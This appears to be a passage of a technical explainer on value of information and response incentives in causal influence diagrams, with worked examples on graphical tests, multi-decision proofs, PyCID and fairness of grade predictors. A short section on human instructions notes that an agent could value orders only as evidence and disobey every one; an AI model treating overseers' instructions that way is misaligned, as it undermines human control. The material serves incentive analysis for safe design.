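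With a single decision, an analyst can therefore delete all the nonrequisite links in one pass. The resulting diagram is called the minimal reduction. With several decisions, deleting one link can make another nonrequisite, so the analyst may have to repeat the test.

Everitt and colleagues credit the soundness half to Fagiuoli and Zaffalon in 1998, Lauritzen and Nilsson in 2001, and Shachter. Much of that earlier work aimed to speed up computation. With 20 yes-or-no observations, a policy has to cover about a million combinations, and every deleted link halves that number. If the test sometimes misses a useless link, it does little harm for this purpose because the calculation just takes longer. But predicting what a system has an incentive to know also requires checking that the variables the test does not rule out could be valuable.

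### Constructing a model where the variable matters

For any graph in which $X$ passes, the completeness proof constructs probabilities that give $X$ positive value. Van Merwijk and colleagues illustrate the simplest case, in which $X$ and $D$ each have an arrow into the utility. Let $X$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and the utility is 1 if its choice matches $X$ and 0 otherwise. An agent that sees $X$ can copy it and always score 1. An agent that doesn't see $X$ averages 0.5 whatever it does, so $X$ is worth 0.5.

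On a longer path without colliders, each variable copies the value of the one before it, and variables off the path are held constant. In the fitness diagram, activity would be 0 or 1 with equal probability, the step count would copy it, and fitness would be 1 if the recommendation matched the activity. The estimated walking distance would be constant. If it copied the step count, the system could work out the activity from the estimate, and the step count would have no value. The proof needs only one model in which $X$ has value, so it can hold any such substitute constant.

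Colliders make the construction harder, because $X$ may reveal nothing about the utility by itself. Suppose the tracker's firmware either reports activity correctly or reverses it. Activity is equally likely to be low or high, the two kinds of firmware are equally likely, and activity and firmware are independent, so the four rows below have equal probability.

| Firmware | Activity | Step count |
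|---|---|---|
| Normal (0) | Low (0) | Low (0) |
| Normal (0) | High (1) | High (1) |
| Reversed (1) | Low (0) | High (1) |
| Reversed (1) | High (1) | Low (0) |

The step count is the exclusive-or of the other two variables, so it is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The system scores 1 if its recommendation matches the activity. If it sees only the step count or only the firmware, activity is still equally likely to be low or high. If it sees both, only one row is possible, so the system can match the activity every time. The firmware is therefore worth 0.5 to a system that has the step count.

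A path may pass through several colliders. The proof then uses a series of independent fair bits $S_0, S_1, \ldots, S_m$. The variable $X$ reveals $S_0$, each observation $O_i$ is the exclusive-or of $S_{i-1}$ and $S_i$, and the utility is 1 if the decision matches $S_m$. Writing $\oplus$ for exclusive-or, the agent can calculate

$$X \oplus O_1 \oplus \cdots \oplus O_m = S_m,$$

because every intermediate bit appears twice and cancels out. Without $X$, the observations show only where the series changes. If $O_1 = 1$ and $O_2 = 0$, for example, the bits could be 0, 1, 1 or 1, 0, 0, with equal probability. The last bit is 1 in one case and 0 in the other, so the agent can only guess. If the agent observes a consequence of a collider instead of the collider itself, the construction has that consequence copy the collider's value.

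After a preprint of the theorem appeared in 2019, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim proved the completeness result independently in 2020, as did Lee and Bareinboim, according to Everitt and colleagues. The result also means that no test using the graph alone can exclude more variables without being wrong about at least one model.

### Why d-connection is not enough

Proving completeness takes more than the theory of d-separation. That theory shows that if $X$ is d-connected to a utility, the utility depends on $X$ in at least one model with that graph. But an agent gains from seeing $X$ only if $X$ can change which decision is best, and dependence does not guarantee that.

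For example, suppose the traveller has no forecast, and the beach is worth 6 on average and the museum 5. An uncle will toss a fair coin and give the traveller a present worth 3 if it lands heads. The traveller's utility depends on the coin, but the beach is better by 1 whether it lands heads or tails, so seeing the toss before booking has no value.

Now suppose that the uncle gives the present only if the traveller chooses the museum. The graph is the same, with arrows from the coin and the activity into satisfaction. The best choice is now the museum after heads, worth 8, and the beach after tails, worth 6. A traveller who sees the toss can therefore expect 7, while one who doesn't should choose the museum and expect 6.5, so seeing the toss is worth 0.5. D-connection cannot distinguish these two models because it depends only on the graph. A completeness proof has to show that every graph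 that passes the test has a model like the second, in which the observation has value.

An earlier attempt at a proof left out this step. In *Welldefined Decision Scenarios*, the online reissue of a 1999 conference paper, Nielsen and Jensen (2013) asked when the order of observations and decisions in a diagram matters. They called a variable "required" for a decision if some choice of probabilities and payoffs makes the optimal strategy depend on it. One of their rules counted a variable as required if it was d-connected to a relevant utility, reasoning that the probabilities of the utility's inputs would then vary with it. Everitt and colleagues object that this establishes only dependence. Nielsen and Jensen gave examples in which the variable changed the best decision but no general construction, and described this half of their main theorem as "apparent from the examples above".

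Their rule also conditioned on the wrong set of variables, everything known before the decision, which includes the variable under test. Someone who already knows an applicant's high school learns nothing from being told it again, so high school is trivially d-separated from accuracy once it is in the known set. Taken literally, the rule would fail to show that the grade predictor needs it. This is easy to correct by removing the variable from the set and adding the decision. Van Merwijk and colleagues consider the missing step in the proof the more important fault. It was also easy to overlook, and in 2019 Everitt and colleagues still credited Nielsen and Jensen with having proved completeness.

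### What the two answers establish

If the test shows that a variable has no value of information, that result holds for every set of probabilities and payoffs that fits the diagram. In the grade-prediction diagram, for example, gender has no value whether the university scores predictions by accuracy, squared error or log loss.

A "yes" means only that the variable has positive value in some model with the same graph. Its value in the model of the actual problem may be tiny or zero, as it was for an informative attribute under the accuracy reward.

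The holiday forecast also passes the test however reliable it is, but it was worth nothing to the traveller when it was right only 55% of the time. Its value is zero at every reliability from 40% to 60%, although it is independent of the weather only at exactly 50%. Below 40%, the traveller can gain by doing the opposite of what the forecast suggests.

When an agent has finitely many decisions and one is better than the rest by a clear margin, weak evidence has a value of exactly zero because it does not change which decision is best.

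Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that a graph can overestimate incentives. They suggested that this might be rare, because Meek had proved in 1995 that d-connected variables are dependent under almost all choices of probabilities, and a similar result could probably be found for incentives. The forecast example counts against this, because its value stays at zero across a whole range of probabilities, while accidental independence disappears if the forecast's reliability moves even slightly away from 50%. An "almost all" theorem for value of information would need extra conditions, such as a continuous range of decisions and a suitable reward.

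The graph also doesn't show how much the information is worth. With the same graph, a forecast is worth 0.05 if it is right 61% of the time and 2 if it is always right.

### How much depends on the graph

A "no" depends on which arrows the diagram leaves out. If gender affected which subjects students chose, and that choice affected their grades, there would be an open path from gender to accuracy, and gender would pass the test.

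Adding causal arrows can change the test's answer from "no" to "yes", but not the reverse, provided that the observations stay the same and $X$ does not end up downstream of the decision, because any path that was open before stays open. An analyst who is unsure about an arrow can therefore include it to be safe, but with enough added arrows the test will no longer rule out any variable.

One objection is that an analyst has to know the causal relationships. Everitt and colleagues reply that these often follow directly from the design of an agent and its objective. Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system that they analysed in 2019, is a good example. The operators toss a coin for each question. If it lands heads, they read the answer and set the system's reward to 0, whether or not the answer was right. If it lands tails, nobody reads the answer, and the reward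 depends on its accuracy. In the diagram for heads, nothing affects the reward, so no variable can have value of information. Because the designers wrote the reward rule, they can be sure of this without knowing anything about the subject of the question.

The reply is less convincing for the grade predictor. The university knows which inputs it supplies and how it measures accuracy, but the "no" for gender depends on a fact about students, namely whether gender affects their schooling or grades. An analyst who doubts the diagram can run the test on several plausible versions, as Everitt and colleagues suggest. This takes little effort, and the open-source Python library PyCID automates the test.

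Uncertainty about probabilities is easier to handle than uncertainty about which arrows to draw. If nobody knows how reliably the step count tracks activity, the analyst can add an unobserved variable for its reliability, with an arrow into the step count. Like the firmware, this variable passes the test once the system has seen the step count. Records from earlier users of the same tracker also depend on its reliability, so they pass too, because they help the system interpret the current reading.

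Diagrams are less suitable when the causal structure changes with events. A step count depends on the user's activity only while the user is wearing the tracker. A single diagram has to include the arrow from activity to step count whether or not the tracker is worn, so the step count passes the test even on days when it cannot help. Everitt and colleagues note that decision trees represent such changes more flexibly, though less compactly.

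## Several decisions and imperfect memory

An agent that makes several decisions may be able to use the same fact in more than one of them. How much it gains from learning the fact early therefore depends on what it can see and do later. The completeness proof for a single decision doesn't account for this, and with several decisions its construction can produce a model in which observing the fact has no value.

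### When a later decision can do the work

Suppose two numbered envelopes each hold a card marked heads or tails. The cards are independent, and each marking is equally likely. A request names one of the envelopes at random. The agent first opens one envelope, then submits a report that names an envelope and says what is on its card. It can see the request before each decision. When it writes the report, it also remembers which envelope it opened and what it found.

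To show that the request has value for the first decision, the one-decision proof would use a path from that decision to the score, and award a point if the value at the end of the path matched the request. Here the path runs through the report, so the agent would score 1 for naming the requested envelope. But it could open either envelope, read the request while writing the report, and still name the right one, so seeing the request before the first decision would add nothing. Van Merwijk and colleagues give an abstract two-decision example in which the construction fails for the same reason.

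A second scoring rule adds a point for correctly stating what is in the named envelope. An agent that sees the request before opening anything opens the requested envelope and scores 2. An agent that sees the request only afterwards has a one-half chance of having opened the right envelope and scoring 2. Otherwise, it does best by naming the requested envelope and guessing the contents, which scores 1.5 on average. Its expected score is therefore 1.75, so seeing the request early is worth 0.25. Both scoring rules fit the same graph, so the graph admits value of information for the request at the first decision, although the model picked by the one-decision construction does not show it.

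### Memory and solubility

A diagram with several decisions has a node for each, and a policy gives a rule for each of these nodes. Early work on influence diagrams often assumed "no forgetting" (perfect recall), meaning that the agent remembers all its past decisions and everything it saw before making them. Lauritzen and Nilsson, in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information*, dropped this assumption to represent agents with limited memory and problems in which different people make the decisions. In their limited-memory diagrams, the agent remembers an earlier decision or observation only if an information link runs from it to the later decision.

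A diagram is soluble if its decisions can be ordered so that the best rule for each one does not depend on the rules used for earlier decisions. The envelope problem is soluble because the best report depends on the request, the envelope opened and the card inside, but not on the agent's reason for opening that envelope. An analyst can therefore work out the best reporting rule first, and then the best rule for opening an envelope.

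There is a graphical test for this too. Give each decision $D^j$ an extra parent $\Pi^j$ that stands for its rule. The diagram is soluble if, for some order of the decisions, every $D^i$ satisfies

$$\{\Pi^j : j < i\} \perp \mathbf{U}(D^i) \mid \mathbf{Fa}(D^i),$$

where $\mathbf{U}(D^i)$ is the set of utilities downstream of $D^i$, and $\mathbf{Fa}(D^i)$ is the decision together with its observations.

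Perfect recall guarantees solubility, because an agent that remembers what it saw and what it chose learns nothing more about the world from the rule it used to choose. But solubility also allows some forgetting. A delivery robot that can see its position and remaining battery can forget the route it took, if nothing else about the route affects the rest of the trip.

*Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives a simple example of a diagram that is not soluble. An agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and chooses heads or tails. It then makes a second decision, seeing only its first, and scores 1 if the second decision matches the coin. If its rule for the first decision was to copy the coin, it should now copy the first decision, and if its rule was to reverse the coin, it should reverse the first decision.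 The first decision is in effect a message about the coin, and the best way to interpret it depends on the rule that produced it.

### Removing links until none can go

In a soluble diagram, the analyst applies the d-separation test to each information link, deletes a link that fails, and repeats the process until every remaining link is requisite.

The repetition is necessary because an observation can pass at first only because of a later link that turns out to be useless. Suppose a traveller tosses a coin, books an activity and later chooses a dinner, remembering both the toss and the booking. The traveller's enjoyment of the activity or the dinner depends only on which one was chosen, not on the coin or the other choice. On the first pass, the coin is requisite for the booking because dinner is downstream of the booking and an open path runs from the coin through the choice of dinner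 to the enjoyment of it.

At dinner, however, both remembered items fail the test, because once the dinner is known they give no further information about how enjoyable it will be. The analyst deletes those two links. Dinner is then no longer downstream of the booking, the coin has no path to the enjoyment of the activity, and the analyst can delete the coin's last link too.

Nilsson and Lauritzen published this procedure in 2000. *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (2013), the online reissue of their paper, gives an example with four decisions that follows the same pattern. The link from the first decision to the third becomes useless only after the links from both of them to the fourth are removed. Nilsson and Lauritzen proved that any optimal policy for the reduced diagram is also optimal for the original. They also proved that the order of deletion makes no difference, so each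 diagram has only one minimal reduction.

Finding the reduction is quick even for large diagrams. According to *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (2011), it takes polynomial time, while the paper's algorithm for finding an optimal policy takes exponential time on many diagrams.

### The 2022 theorem

Nilsson and Lauritzen's results show that a deleted link has no value in any model. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved in 2022 that a surviving link can have value if it starts at a chance variable, which the earlier results had not shown. In a soluble diagram with a link from a chance variable $X$ to a decision $D$, $X$ has positive value of information for $D$ in some model if and only if the link survives in the minimal reduction. The same holds for a hypothetical link if the diagram stays soluble when the link is added.

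The proof has to construct a model for every surviving link. Like the one-decision proof, it starts with a path along which $D$ affects a utility and a path that makes $X$ informative about that utility. If another decision lies on one of these paths, the proof gives that decision a matching task and a separate term in the score. The paths for the new task may run through more decisions, which then need tasks as well. The tasks form a tree with the original one at its root.

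In the envelope problem, the point for stating the contents correctly serves as the extra task. The agent can be certain of earning that point only if it reports on the envelope it opened. A perfect score therefore requires it to open the requested envelope, which it can't do reliably without seeing the request.

Different tasks may need the same variable for different purposes. Van Merwijk and colleagues deal with this by giving each task its own copy of the variable, building a model on the enlarged graph, and merging the copies into a single variable that holds all their values. They prove that merging preserves any positive value of information.

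The argument works backwards from the last decision, where the agent must complete that decision's task to get a perfect score. Given that it will, it must also complete the task at the decision before, and so on back to $D$, where it has to reproduce $X$. In the constructed model, it cannot do this without observing $X$. The argument relies on solubility, which allows the analyst to settle each later decision rule without knowing the earlier ones.

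### Remembering one's own decisions

The theorem leaves out links that start at decisions, because a remembered decision can pass the test and still be worthless in every model. The smallest example has two decisions that both affect the utility, with a link from the first to the second and no chance variables. Suppose the agent scores 1 if it makes the same choice twice. The first choice is requisite for the second because it has an arrow directly into the utility. But the agent can plan to choose 0 both times and score 1 without remembering its first choice.

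This works for any payoffs, because the agent never needs to randomize. Lee and Bareinboim prove in *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies* that at least one optimal policy is always deterministic. A randomizing policy's expected score is an average of the scores of deterministic policies, so it can't exceed the highest of them. In this example, a deterministic first decision is a constant, so the agent can build it into the rule for the second.

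The argument assumes that the agent carries out its plan. If its first choice is carried out wrongly 10% of the time, the action it performs is a chance variable, and observing that action raises the expected score from 0.9 to 1. An agent that is still learning and tries out actions at random could also benefit from remembering what it did, even though that memory would not improve the optimal policy.

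In the coin example of Carey and colleagues, remembering the first decision does matter, because that decision can carry information about a chance variable. With a link from the first decision to the second, the agent copies the coin at the first decision and copies the first decision at the second, for a score of 1. Without the link, the second decision is a guess and the expected score is 0.5. Planning ahead can't replace this memory, because when the agent makes its plan, it doesn't know how the coin will land.

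### What can be ruled out without solubility

Some of the one-decision results hold whether or not a diagram is soluble. A decision's observations are worthless if the decision can't affect any utility. Any single observation that fails the d-separation test is also worthless. In 2020, Lee and Bareinboim published a stronger criterion that also covers remembered decisions and can remove several observations at once.

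It uses two facts about optimal policies. The first is that they can be deterministic, so anyone who knows everything the agent saw before a decision can treat the decision as known too. Adding these implied decisions to the known variables blocks more paths. In the example where the agent has to make the same choice twice, the first choice can be treated as known without any observations, and the test now correctly shows that remembering it has no value.

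The other fact is that agents don't need a shared random signal to coordinate. Suppose two robots each choose the left or right door without seeing the other's choice, and score a point if they choose differently. Both can see a display that shows a random digit $c$. The display passes the ordinary test for each robot, because the other robot's choice might depend on it. But for any policy,

$$\mathbb{E}[U] = \sum_c P(c)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid c] \;\leq\; \max_c \mathbb{E}[U \mid c].$$

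The robots can therefore find the digit at which their policy does best and always act as if the display showed it. For example, one robot can always go left and the other right. Lee and Bareinboim's criterion extends this to signals whose best fixed value depends on other observations. In one of their examples, two actions start with three observations between them. Fixing one observation makes an action constant, which allows a second observation to be fixed, so the two actions need only the remaining one.

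Lee and Bareinboim also describe an agent that does worse by observing and controlling everything it can. Its expected reward is 0.75, but would be 1 if it left one of the variables alone. That variable would then match a hidden coin that affects the reward, and the agent destroys the match by setting the variable. This doesn't contradict the result that free information can't hurt, because the loss comes from the extra control. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also discusses an example with these two rewards.

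### Which conditions are necessary

Lee and Bareinboim proved that an observation has no value when their conditions hold. They left open whether it can have value whenever those conditions fail, a question that Carey and colleagues partly answered in 2024.

They studied a condition for removing some observations from a set of decisions. For someone who knows those decisions and the remaining observations, learning which rules the agent followed must give no further information about the utility. In the coin example, this fails for the link from the first decision to the second. If the second decision was heads, someone who learns that its rule was to copy the first can infer that the first was heads too, which may be evidence about the coin.

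Their theorem assumes that every decision can affect the utility and that every observation passes the ordinary d-connection test. It also assumes that a strong form of this failure holds throughout the diagram, meaning that each decision's rule remains informative about the utility even when all the other relevant decisions and observations are known. Then every observation, even one of a past decision, has positive value in at least one model. The theorem needs these assumptions for the whole diagram because, as in the soluble case, proving that one observation matters involves giving tasks to other decisions.

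The main difficulty is that an earlier decision may pass on the information that the link is supposed to provide. Suppose a coin selects one of the two envelopes, and the agent sees that envelope's number and contents before its first decision. Before its second decision, the agent sees its first decision and, if the link is present, the envelope's number. If the final answer is a single bit that the agent can work out at the first decision, the agent can use that decision to pass on the bit, and the link has no value.

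Carey and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a longer answer than the first decision can convey. In the envelope example, the first decision can only be "heads" or "tails", while the second must name an envelope and correctly state its contents. An agent that sees the number can always do this. Without the number, the agent could always name envelope 1 and repeat the message, which is always right if the coin selected envelope 1 and right half the time otherwise. That gives an expected score of 0.75, the highest possible without the number, so the link is worth 0.25.

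This method does not work for every diagram. In one case, Carey and colleagues added noise to another variable that would otherwise have revealed the observation. The best expected score was then 10.99 with the link and at most 10.95 without it. They then added two more decisions. The agent could choose these so that their exclusive-or equalled the observation, which let it recover the observation exactly at the later decision and score 11 without the link.

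Carey and colleagues left open whether Lee and Bareinboim's other conditions are necessary. So if the 2020 criterion doesn't remove an observation and the 2024 theorem doesn't apply, the observation might still be worthless in every model with the same graph.

### Instructions from a human

Van Merwijk and colleagues apply their test to a supervision POMDP, a model that Milli and colleagues introduced in 2017. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the agent can't see the full state. At each step of the supervision POMDP, a human suggests an action, the agent sees the suggestion and acts, and the reward depends on things that the human knows more about than the agent does. The analysis treats the human's way of making suggestions as fixed, so the suggestions are chance variables.

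This diagram keeps all its links, and each order can have value for the action that follows it. Suppose a person is equally likely to want tea or coffee and always orders the one they want. A robot that hears the order can always bring the right drink, while one that doesn't will be right half the time, so the order is worth 0.5. The same holds in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a related model in which the human's actions also change the state directly.

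Designers want orders to have value here. If orders had none, an optimal policy could ignore them, and training for reward would give the agent no reason to listen. Carey and colleagues make a similar point about corrective instructions from a human overseer.

However, an order can be valuable to an agent that does not obey it, because the agent uses the order only as evidence about what will earn reward. For example, if people reliably asked for the opposite of what they wanted, their orders would be valuable to an agent that disobeyed every one. An order has no value if it does not change the agent's best action, which may happen when the agent is already fairly sure what the person wants and the person often asks for the wrong thing.

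### Running the test in PyCID

*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) explains how to use the library that automates these tests. The user specifies the arrows, the decision nodes and the utility nodes, and the library returns the variables that can have value of information. For the grade-prediction diagram, it returns high school, which the predictor observes, and education and the actual grade, which the predictor doesn't observe.

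If the user also supplies the probabilities and payoffs, PyCID can find an optimal policy and calculate the value of a variable. In the version Fox and colleagues describe, the graphical tests for incentives worked only on diagrams with one decision. Van Merwijk and colleagues added the test for several decisions when they published their theorem.

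## What the theory says about sensitive attributes

A university that doesn't want its grade predictions to depend on race could ask whether race has value of information, meaning that the predictor would become more accurate if it also received each applicant's race. It could also ask whether the most accurate predictor already treats applicants differently because of their race, through an input such as high school. Everitt and colleagues showed in 2021 that these two questions can have opposite answers, and that withholding an input from the predictor can reverse both.

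### Response incentives

Whether a decision depends on an attribute, in the causal sense, is a matter of what would happen if the attribute changed. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the policy and the model's random inputs as they were. Write $\varepsilon$ for the random inputs, $D(\varepsilon)$ for the resulting decision, and $D_x(\varepsilon)$ for the decision with the same random inputs after an intervention sets $X$ to $x$. A policy responds to $X$ if

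$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$$

for at least one $x$ and one $\varepsilon$. The variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. Gender therefore has no response incentive in the grade-prediction diagram, where at least one optimal predictor ignores it.

The agent cannot adapt to the intervention, which Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe in a later Alignment Forum post as a change made after the policy is in place. Value of information, by contrast, compares the best policy with the observation to the best policy without it.

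The graphical test uses the minimal reduction, which is the diagram with its nonrequisite links removed. A single-decision diagram admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from $X$ to the decision.

One half of the proof relies on there being an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations. If the reduced diagram has no directed path from $X$ to the decision, changing $X$ cannot alter anything this policy uses, so its decision stays the same.

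For the other half, Everitt and colleagues construct a model in which every optimal policy has to respond to $X$. In the general case, $X$ always equals 1, and an observation that the agent needs carries the product of $X$ and a useful signal. Setting $X$ to 0 erases the signal and so changes the decisions of any agent that relies on it. A variable can therefore have a response incentive even if it is constant and observing it would provide no information.

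### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a decision is fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. In the notation for a single decision, a policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute $A$ if

$$\Pr(D_{a'} = d \mid z, a) = \Pr(D = d \mid z, a)$$

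for every decision $d$, every pair of attribute values $a$ and $a'$, and every set of observations $z$ that can occur with $a$. The right-hand side is the probability of decision $d$ for people with attribute $a$ and observations $z$. The left-hand side is the probability that the same people would have received $d$ if their attribute had been $a'$. Changing the attribute may also change the observations. An applicant of another race might have attended another school, and the predictor would then have received that school as its input.

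A theorem by Everitt and colleagues connects this definition to response incentives. If $A$ has a response incentive, no optimal policy is counterfactually fair with respect to it, and if $A$ has none, at least one optimal policy is. Randomness is the only complication, because counterfactual fairness compares probabilities while a response is a difference in a single case. If an optimal policy is counterfactually fair but sometimes chooses at random, a new policy can always take the first decision, in some fixed order, that the old policy might have taken. The new policy is also optimal. Because the old policy is fair, the decisions it might have taken are the same in the actual and counterfactual cases, so the new policy makes the same choice in both and does not respond to $A$.

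Kusner et al. showed that a decision can be counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute only if the attribute is upstream of the decision. In the grade-prediction diagram, both gender and race are upstream of the prediction, so a predictor could be unfair with respect to either. The test for a response incentive is narrower, and only race meets it. Gender is a nonrequisite observation, so the minimal reduction has no link from gender to the prediction, but it keeps the path from race through high school. A university whose predictor responds to gender could therefore remove that response without losing accuracy, whereas removing a response to race may reduce accuracy.

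### The grade predictor with and without high school

Suppose, for example, that applicants come from two racial groups of equal size, A and B, and from two high schools. The strong school takes 80% of group A and 40% of group B. Its students go on to average a grade of 70, and students from the weak school average 60, regardless of race. The university scores predictions by squared error.

A predictor that receives the high school should predict 70 or 60, depending on the school. Race would add nothing, so its value of information is zero. To find out whether the predictor responds to race, we also need to know which school each student would have attended as a member of the other group. Suppose a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 represents everything besides race that affects a student's schooling. Students in group A attend the strong school if their number is below 0.8, and students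 in group B if it is below 0.4.

Students in group B with numbers between 0.4 and 0.8 attend the weak school and receive a prediction of 60, but they would have attended the strong school and received 70 had they been in group A. They make up two-thirds of group B's students at the weak school. Since the only optimal policy here is to predict 70 for the strong school and 60 for the weak one, race has a response incentive.

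Everitt and colleagues suggest removing high school from the predictor's inputs. Its best prediction is then 66 for everyone. This prediction does not respond to race, but race has become worth observing. A predictor that received it would predict 68 for group A and 64 for group B, moving each prediction by 2 and reducing the expected squared error by 4.

| Inputs to the predictor | Value of observing race | Response incentive on race |
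|---|---|---|
| Gender, high school | 0 | Yes |
| Gender | 4 | No |
| Gender, race | 4 | Yes |
| Gender, race, high school | 0 | Yes |

For the last two rows, the value is what the predictor would lose if the university removed race from its inputs. In the last row, race is a useless input, but the predictor still responds to race through high school. Deleting the race column from that predictor's data would not reduce its accuracy, and two-thirds of group B's students at the weak school would still get the same lower prediction.

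### Why withholding an input can make another one valuable

Race was redundant when high school was available, because high school blocked the only path from race to accuracy that could carry information. If the university withholds high school, that path opens and race can become informative.

In this model, withholding a student's high school from the predictor raises the expected squared error by 24. Using race instead would reduce the error by only 4, because race only weakly predicts which school a student attended. But training would still reward the predictor for using any available substitute, and Everitt and colleagues warn that the predictor can gain access to race through unanticipated correlations with its inputs.

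For example, suppose the application form also records which of two districts a student lives in. Race affects where people live, so that 90% of one group live in one district and 90% of the other group live in the other, but the district has no effect on schooling. If the predictor receives the high school, the district is a nonrequisite observation. Without the high school, the district helps predict the student's race, and through race the school. The best predictions are then 67.6 for one district and 64.4 for the other, which reduces squared error by 2.56. Race again has a response incentive, this time through the district.

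After removing an input, a designer therefore has to run the test on all the remaining inputs as a set. Observing race directly would still be worth 1.44 to the predictor that has the district, so any additional input that helps identify a student's race could also be valuable.

Withholding an input can also make an attribute less valuable. In the fitness-tracker example, the system gained from knowing the firmware only because it had a step count to interpret. Similarly, a sensitive attribute that affects how accurately a test measures ability is valuable because it helps the predictor interpret the test result. That value disappears if the predictor does not receive the result.

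### Same inputs, different objectives

In the early 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell reported in 1975 that within departments, women were admitted at about the same rate as men, and sometimes at a slightly higher one. Women had applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place.

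Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal diagrams, argued that this was not discrimination, because gender affected admission only through the choice of department. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues point out that his argument assumes something about why the university considered department choice. They compare two imaginary universities that both want good students and use department choice in admissions. One uses it to fit the right number of students into each department. The other also wants fewer women, and secretly lowers the admission rate in the departments that women tend to choose.

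The causal path from gender through department choice to admission is the same in both cases. Both universities need to observe department choice, so both diagrams admit a response incentive on gender, but they differ in whether gender has value of information. The university that is filling departments gains nothing from learning an applicant's gender once it knows the department. The other university has gender in its objective and could reach its goal more precisely if it observed gender directly. Everitt and colleagues suggest that it may be using department choice to infer gender, which could make it guilty of disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.

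Another approach, path-specific fairness, labels each causal path as fair or unfair. The path through department choice would be labeled fair at the first university and unfair at the second. But assigning these labels requires knowing what the university is trying to achieve, and so does drawing its influence diagram.

However, a positive value of information is weak evidence of a discriminatory purpose. Carey and colleagues give the example of a recruiter trying to put forward candidates an employer will hire. If the employer favours men, gender has value for the recruiter, who has to treat men and women differently to maximize placements, even though the recruiter's objective does not include gender. The same would be true of a model trained on the employer's past decisions.

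Everitt and colleagues say in their post that value of information and response incentives give clues about when a system is using one variable as a proxy for another, but that a formal understanding is still an open problem. Value of information shows whether a better guess at gender would help, and a response incentive shows whether gender affects the decision.

### Disparities that training introduces

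Predictions can also differ between groups by more than the outcomes do. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, measure this by comparing two gaps. Let $Y$ be the outcome that serves as the training label, $\hat{Y}$ the prediction, and $a_0$ and $a_1$ two groups. The average total variation of a quantity $V$ is the difference between the groups' averages,

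$$\mathrm{ATV}(V) = \mathbb{E}[V \mid a_1] - \mathbb{E}[V \mid a_0],$$

and the introduced total variation is

$$\mathrm{ITV} = |\mathrm{ATV}(\hat{Y})| - |\mathrm{ATV}(Y)|.$$

It is positive if the predictions have a wider gap than the outcomes.

In the first example, a model predicts whether job applicants will pass a test and receives only their degree subject. Eighty percent of the men have degrees in mathematics and the rest in statistics, while the proportions for women are reversed. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so the pass rates for men and women differ by only 1.2 percentage points.

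Under squared error, the best predictions are 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians, and the gap between men and women is again 0.012. If the reward is classification accuracy, the best policy predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. It predicts a pass for 80% of men and 20% of women, a gap of 0.6, so the introduced total variation is 0.588. If men and women apply in equal numbers, knowing the degree raises accuracy only from 50% to 51%, so a very small value of information is enough to produce a very large disparity.

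Ashurst and colleagues proved that some choice of loss can produce such an incentive if and only if a requisite input is d-connected to the sensitive attribute. Many realistic diagrams meet that condition, including this one, where degree subject is the requisite input.

The condition is stricter for losses under which the best prediction is the average outcome given the inputs. Squared error and log loss both have this property. The attribute must then also be missing from the inputs and d-connected to the utility given those inputs. This extra condition is the graphical test for value of information. The reason is visible in one line of algebra. Writing $Z$ for the inputs, the average prediction for group $a$ is

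$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{Y} \mid a] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}(Y \mid Z) \mid a\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}(Y \mid Z, a) \mid a\big] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid a].$$

The middle step is valid if the attribute is already an input, or if it provides no information about the outcome beyond what the inputs provide. In either case, each group's average prediction equals its average outcome, and the optimal predictor introduces no disparity.

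Another identity in the same paper uses mutual information, written $I$, in place of differences between averages:

$$I(\hat{Y}; A) - I(Y; A) = I(\hat{Y}; A \mid Y) - I(Y; A \mid \hat{Y}).$$

The left-hand side measures how much dependence on the attribute the model has introduced. The last term is the value, under log loss, that the attribute would have for someone who could see only the model's prediction. This term cannot be negative, so if predictions are independent of the attribute among people with the same outcome, the model cannot have introduced any dependence by this measure.

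A graph that meets the conditions admits an incentive to introduce disparity, but a particular model with that graph may not have one. To see how often such models do, Ashurst and colleagues generated random six-variable models that met the relevant conditions, 1,000 for each version of the test. The introduced total variation was above 0.01 in 20% of models when the reward was accuracy, and in 16% under losses such as squared error. The models' probabilities were chosen at random, so these percentages could be quite different for real applicants' data.

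### When adding the attribute helps

The extra condition fails if the sensitive attribute is already an input, so under squared error or log loss, giving the predictor the attribute always removes the incentive to introduce disparity. This counts against "fairness through unawareness", the policy of leaving sensitive attributes out of the data.

Ashurst and colleagues illustrate the result with a music course. Half of the men and half of the women have high aptitude. Students with high aptitude pass the final test 95% of the time, and the others 5% of the time, so men and women pass equally often. The predictor receives only the result of an initial test that is biased against women. All the men with high aptitude pass it, but only 90% of the women with high aptitude do. Students with low aptitude pass it 5% of the time, whatever their gender.

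Gender has value here because it helps the predictor interpret the initial test. A man who failed certainly has low aptitude, while a woman who failed may have been unlucky. The table gives the best predicted probability of passing the final test under squared error.

| Student | Gender not observed | Gender observed |
|---|---|---|
| Man who passed the initial test | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Woman who passed | 0.905 | 0.903 |
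| Man who failed | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Woman who failed | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| Average for men | 0.520 | 0.500 |
| Average for women | 0.480 | 0.500 |

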